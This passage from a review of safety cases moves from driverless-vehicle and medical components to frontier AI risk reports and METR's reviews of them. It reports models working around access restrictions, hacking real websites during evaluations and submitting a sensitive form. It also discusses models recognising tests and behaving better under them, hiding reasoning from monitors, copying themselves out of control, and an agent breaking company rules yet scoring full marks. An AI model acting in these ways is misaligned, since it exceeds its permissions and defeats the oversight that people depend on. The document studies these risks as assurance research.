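The result also depends on what counts as an observation, as do the upper bounds on SMIRK's miss rate. Within 50 metres and with its anomaly detector on, SMIRK correctly detected the pedestrian in 84,085 images and missed one in 2,927. If each image counts as an observation, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.00002. If each human figure instead counts as one observation of whether SMIRK meets the 7% limit, two figures support the claim and the construction worker probably contradicts it. Belief is then 0.4, disbelief 0.2 and uncertainty 0.4, which much better reflects how little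 the tests show about the effect of people's appearance.

The method can also update confidence while the system operates. A monitor counts the frames in which the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones. Confidence rises gradually while there are no violations, and a violation immediately turns some belief into disbelief. Herd and colleagues depart from standard Bayesian updating to get this quick reaction. They tested the idea in a simulator, which provides the position of every cone, but a real car would need another way to detect missed cones.

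### Do reviewers find the flaws?

The most direct way to compare these methods would be to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many of them reviewers find with and without each method. The sepsis researchers did something similar when they gave doctors deliberately unsafe advice, but they tested how the doctors responded to recommendations, not to a safety argument. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies of their cards for future work, and an illustration such as Hawkins's insulin pump cannot show how often reviewers would miss a flaw.

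SMIRK would suit such an experiment because its published argument contains several known flaws. The researchers would also need a corrected version for comparison, because a reviewer who objected to everything would find every flaw in the published one.

### Commercial driverless vehicles

Companies with driverless vehicles on public roads have much more operating experience than any of these projects, but they publish less of their safety arguments. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, released the framework of its safety case in 2021. The framework divides the claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, described in a 2023 paper how it builds its safety case and judges whether the case is credible.

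Neither document contains the full evidence behind the company's claims, so readers cannot check those claims as they can check SMIRK's. According to Herd and colleagues, an argument is valid under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, only if evidence supports all its claims and that evidence is sound. A framework does not give outsiders enough information to judge whether either condition is met. Waymo also publishes crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers. These figures test the overall safety claim more directly than an argument can, but they provide little information about very rare hazards or newly released software.

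Outside auditors could examine the private evidence, but the value of an audit depends on what they look at. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Auditors who review a company's procedures can confirm that its engineers followed them, but to judge whether the vehicles are safe enough, they would also need to see the failed tests and the reasons the company gave for accepting the remaining risk.

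## What the cases imply for arguments about advanced AI

Driverless-vehicle companies publish the frameworks of their safety cases but keep most of the evidence private. Developers of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them) also publish frameworks, and one now publishes long safety arguments with some of the evidence.

Clymer and colleagues proposed building blocks for such arguments in 2024. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues redrew these in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). A developer first argues that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. If the model becomes too capable for that, the developer can argue instead that controls contain it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers can oversee it. These were templates, and nobody had yet filled them in for a model as capable as today's.

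### What developers publish now

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases and a risk report every three to six months (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Of the developers' recent documents, the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) is the closest to a complete safety case. The 186-page report covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which the company does not plan to release. The chapter on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) makes eight numbered claims and supports several of them with narrower claims. It then lists limitations and rates the overall risk.

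OpenAI has moved more slowly towards this form. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs, and warns that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

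OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI contains its models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour, and after release it adds protection against misuse. The document describes how the company manages risk, so readers still cannot examine a safety case for any particular model.

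According to Habli and colleagues, the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks, and discusses using safety cases to show that the company has done enough to prevent misuse. A framework like this sets out what the company would have to argue, but it contains no argument about a particular model.

Developers also publish some of this material in response to new laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

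### How Anthropic's argument fits together

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the August report claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown but limited to certain contexts. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

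The total is the sum over the three kinds. This resembles the fault tree for the underwater vehicle, except that Anthropic states its main claims in words. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm.

Readers can interpret those words very differently. Someone who takes them to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of mitigation gets a 0.4% chance of unmitigated harm, while someone who takes them to mean 5% and 50% gets 2.5%, about six times as much. Stating the judgements as numbers would show where two readers disagree, though it would not make the judgements more accurate.

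The eight claims also depend on each other. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one were false. A single defeater for Claim 1 could therefore undermine much of the argument.

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February. It concludes that its claims would justify the same rating now, but it rates the risk "low" because its uncertainty has grown.

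### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

The questions asked of the component cases also apply to one claim in the August report, because it compares a measurement with a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which a LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic wrote in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In effect, it was claiming that its models could not double the pace.

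The first issue is how the threshold was set. In the stop-sign example, engineers could derive a limit for each camera frame from a tolerable number of missed signs. A doubling of research speed has no comparable link to a tolerable amount of harm. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls it an early warning threshold, and it is more useful as a warning than as a boundary between safe and unsafe. Anthropic also revised the threshold's wording in the same report that applied it. Thezvi accepts the new version but expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

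Component safety cases, such as one for a pedestrian detector, rely on the component doing well on tests, but a claim that an advanced model lacks an ability relies on the model doing badly. The tests stop supporting that claim once the model does well, which has already happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even a poor score would not prove that the model lacks the ability, because the testers might have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

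Different measures can also give different impressions of the same model's capability. Thezvi reports that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A general index can understate the research ability of a model that its developer has specialised for research.

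METR later used that index to measure the pace of progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
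| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

To show that the pace was below a limit of 2, a safety engineer would need the top of the confidence interval to be below 2, but here it is 2.8. These figures include evidence from after July, so they do not prove that the August claim was wrong at the time, but they do show that the measurement is far from able to support such a claim.

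The index also covers only well-specified tasks, so it may miss changes in work that is hard to score, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. It does not separate AI's contribution from that of additional staff or computing power. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on whether the threshold applies to the whole increase or only to AI's share, and on how much AI was already helping in the earlier period.

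Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than the public version of its August report, which showed that the company was below the limit but not how narrowly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of acceleration just below the limit of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

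METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR, which had seen the private version and other unpublished data, thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

An argument like this can also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The August report covers models up to 15 July, and METR's review of it appeared 113 days later. By then, the company could already have been using more capable models.

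Developers can reduce this problem by stating in advance which changes will leave an argument valid. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic did this in its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, arguing that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Such a scope partly serves the purpose of an operational design domain, because readers can tell when a new model falls outside it.

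### What outside evaluators can see

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments and rejected one. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more positive about the evidence in a separate report on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, describing it as generally clear but asking for more analysis in places.

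The terms of access have varied a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms.

The assessment of research speed went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's evaluators spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, together working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

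Readers outside the company did not get the same access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

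This is still a better check than any of the component cases received. METR examined the private evidence, disagreed with the company in public and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Because of that list, readers know where they must take METR's judgement on trust.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

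Other possible checks are weaker. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report but did not do so for the August edition. That edition does include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which criticised the report on at least one point. Such a review may be a good way to find errors, but it cannot count as independent evidence of safety because the reviewer is the kind of system under assessment.

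### Practices worth keeping

The component cases suggest three practices that would work for general-purpose models with little alteration.

A developer can make each threshold traceable by recording the danger it represents, the evidence for each decision and what happens when a model crosses it. OpenAI did some of this for its model Astra. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

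Public logs of known failures are also worth keeping. In October, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action by Claude, some on government websites. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and in another it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company reports minimal real-world impact, and withholds the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

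Like SMIRK's log, which left out the construction worker, this one contains only what the developer noticed and chose to record. Readers also can't calculate a failure rate from its examples without knowing how many similar tasks Claude had performed and what share of them someone had checked. The log is still useful because hazards often become apparent only in use, as they did with the prostate cancer software, and because a later safety case can be tested against the log.

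The third practice is to measure each safeguard's drawbacks. SMIRK's anomaly detector prevented false alarms but added many missed pedestrians, and the team could report both numbers. For a filter that blocks dangerous requests, the equivalent drawback is the legitimate work it refuses. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of past incidents, and reports that the system caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. A reader would also want to know how many harmless actions it stopped, in order to judge the trade-off. Past incidents may also be easier to catch than new ones, because the developer already knows what they look like.

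Developers also need to check that a safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report. Better tests of the model or the filter would not have revealed the gap. AMLAS's log of deployment assumptions is designed to catch this kind of error, but only if somebody tests each entry. Regularly sending a harmless test request through every route to the model could have exposed the missing filter.

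### Runs that nobody flagged

Logs of agents' actions create a further difficulty, because an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) examined 456 recorded runs of customer-service agents for a telephone company, taken from a public benchmark. In one run, the agent read that the contract on a phone line had ended, restored the line anyway and got full marks. In another, the agent read twice that a customer had data left and then sold the customer more.

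Huang added one method of checking at a time and counted how many runs at least one method had flagged:

| Methods in use | Runs flagged, out of 456 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | 231 |
| Plus a check of company rules | 391 |
| Plus a simple check that each action had a valid reason | 401 |
| Plus a monitor that predicts failure early in a run | 407 |

Of the 225 runs that passed the benchmark's scoring, the other methods flagged 176. Huang stresses that the remaining 49 may contain problems that none of the methods can detect, so they are not evidence of good behaviour.

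Agreement between methods can also mislead. The early-warning monitor was trained on the benchmark's labels, so its agreement with the benchmark's score does not confirm that either is right, even though they flagged 161 runs in common and chance would give 93. The two sign-reading networks in the aviation case had a similar weakness, because both could miss the same sign.

Some claims about agents can be much firmer. A simple program can block any command to restore a line whose record shows an ended contract. If every such command goes through the program, and the program checks the current record, the agent cannot break that rule. But the program cannot correct a wrong record or make the agent take a step it has skipped.

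Huang proposes a ledger that sorts each requirement into established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The ledger would suit a risk report well because readers could see which claims have only partial support, though it would still omit requirements that nobody has thought of.

### An open list of uses and hazards

Each component case covered a bounded task. SMIRK only had to handle one road with at most one pedestrian, and its developers still left children out of the training data. A single general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and operate websites. Developers can restrict who uses it and what it can access. Anthropic, for example, keeps Model 2 inside the company, but its staff can still give the model almost any kind of work.

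A hazard analysis has no obvious stopping point without a bounded task. Anthropic's argument about misalignment covers eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that copies itself out of the company's control and one that secretly weakens safety research. One of the argument's eight claims is that this analysis of threats is sufficient.

Thezvi rejects that claim. A developer who lists eight dangers and prepares for each has shown little about a ninth. The eight would be better evidence if the developer had built its safeguards without considering them and the safeguards still worked. AMLAS applies the same idea to images by withholding verification data from the developers. An outside evaluator could apply it to hazards by inventing attack scenarios in secret and testing the safeguards against them. The results would still depend on the evaluator's imagination, but they would at least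 measure how the safeguards handle attacks the developer didn't plan for.

### When a model may recognise a test

An advanced model may recognise a test from its contents and behave differently, which undermines the evidence from testing. This problem did not arise in the component cases, because a pedestrian detector cannot recognise a test and behave better during it.

A small extension of the earlier formula for failure-free tests shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of real situations of some kind, recognises a share a of the tests, and always behaves well in those. Each test then exposes the problem with probability (1 − a)p. If the model passes n independent tests, the 95% upper bound becomes:

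p is at most about 3 ÷ (n × (1 − a))

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on p after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No bound |

Running more tests can compensate if the model recognises half of them, but no number of tests will help if it recognises all of them. The developer also has to estimate the fraction it recognises, a, which is hard because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

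Anthropic's distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment does not remove the difficulty because, as thezvi points out, the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such misalignment would not show up in any test the model recognised, but it could appear throughout real use.

Comparisons between models are also harder to interpret. Suppose a new model misbehaves less often than its predecessor in the same test, but remarks more often that it is being tested. Its training may have made it better behaved, or it may have become better at recognising the test. Only the first explanation would make the model safer in use.

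In the limitations of its August report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, but argues that this awareness only partially undermines its assessment. Thezvi thinks it would undermine the assessment much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. The tests exist to detect such a model, which would also have the most reason to behave well during them.

A model's written reasoning may reveal some of what its actions hide, but training can weaken that evidence too. If a developer penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them. Anyone monitoring only the written reasoning could mistake this for an improvement. Thezvi lists grading pressure on models' reasoning among the problems the August report discloses. The same effect could weaken Claim 1 in Anthropic's argument, which relies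 partly on models being bad at keeping things out of their written reasoning.

Evidence from real use is less exposed to this problem because the situations are not staged. But developers can collect it only after the model has real access, and somebody has to notice the failures. Thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice unintended internet access in its own evaluations, including three incidents in which models hacked real websites, until it did a large review of past runs. Developers can limit the danger by starting with few users and little access, then expanding as evidence accumulates, though a model might behave differently once it has more access.

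### The argument for whole-system safety engineering

Habli and colleagues, who work at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, argue that developers of advanced AI should keep the methods that engineers use for other dangerous systems. Their BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) is a template in GSN with four connected parts:

- An ethical argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, and asks who gets the benefits and who bears the risks.
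- A system argument covers the complete system and the people around it, including what happens outside its intended conditions.
- A model argument for a specific purpose follows AMLAS.
- A model argument for general-purpose AI deals with dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

The paper's main objection is to judging a model by its capabilities alone. Its example is a threshold for models that could help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. A model cannot cause that harm by itself. Someone must want to cause it, have the materials, and have access to the model. Each of these conditions is an opportunity to intervene that a developer could overlook by testing only the model's capabilities.

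Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between system and model with another sepsis treatment model. Clinicians identified sudden changes in vasopressor dose as a hazard. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while doctors had made them in 3%. The developers changed the model's inputs and added a penalty for such changes, which reduced the figure to 8%. The team could trace this improvement to a term in the training objective that addressed the hazard, and could also see that the model still recommended large changes more often than doctors had made them.

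This approach could catch faults like Anthropic's missing filters. That fault was in the connection between a safeguard and one group of users, so an assessment of the model alone would not have found it. An AI company's offices and computers are also a system, with staff, permissions and access to the next model's training data. Engineers can map these and look for hazards, as the York and Oxford team did in the hospital.

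The BIG argument has its own weaknesses. Most of it is a structure for others to fill in, and its examples cover separate parts instead of one complete case. The templates for the first three parts are York's own methods. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety, and they call urgently for case studies on real AI systems. The component cases support that call, but they also show that teams can follow these methods and still leave their most important claims without evidence.

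### The argument for something different

The opposing view is that some dangers of advanced AI arise before deployment. A model that hides its abilities or undermines oversight could cause harm during training or testing, before anyone has decided what to use it for, and could then bring the same fault into every product built on it. On this view, developers should first establish what the model can do and whether they can control it, because analyzing each hospital or car separately would come too late and repeat the same work thousands of times.

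A stronger version of this view is that safety engineers' usual methods assume components fail by accident. Under that assumption, engineers can estimate a component's failure rate from tests and add an independent monitor. If a model can recognise tests or exploit gaps in monitoring, neither step is reliable without evidence about the model itself, which a better description of the surrounding system would not provide.

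York's best reply is that training and testing are contexts too. A test that gives a model internet access has users, permissions, possible victims and hazards, which its designers can analyse beforehand. When Anthropic's models hacked real websites during evaluations, they could reach those websites only because the test environment gave them internet access that nobody had intended. Safety engineers also have experience with deliberate harm, as the defence guidance on attacks shows, although the attacker is normally outside the system.

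Advocates of other arguments can reply that even a perfect analysis of the test environment depends on an estimate of the model's ability to escape it. Habli and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that behaviours such as hiding abilities during tests are a concern in any context, and that developers should establish with high confidence that models do not exhibit them. They would then assess the safety risk once the context is known.

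The two sides therefore disagree less about which arguments developers need than about which one should come first. While a model is in training, the developer may not yet know its uses, so the argument about capabilities and control has to come first. When a hospital wants to use the finished model, it has to start with the whole-system argument and treat the developer's report as one piece of evidence. The hospital would need to know which version the report covers, what the tests left out and which later changes would invalidate its conclusions. Redacted evidence would be as much of a problem for the hospital as for the public, unless the developer shared it in confidence.
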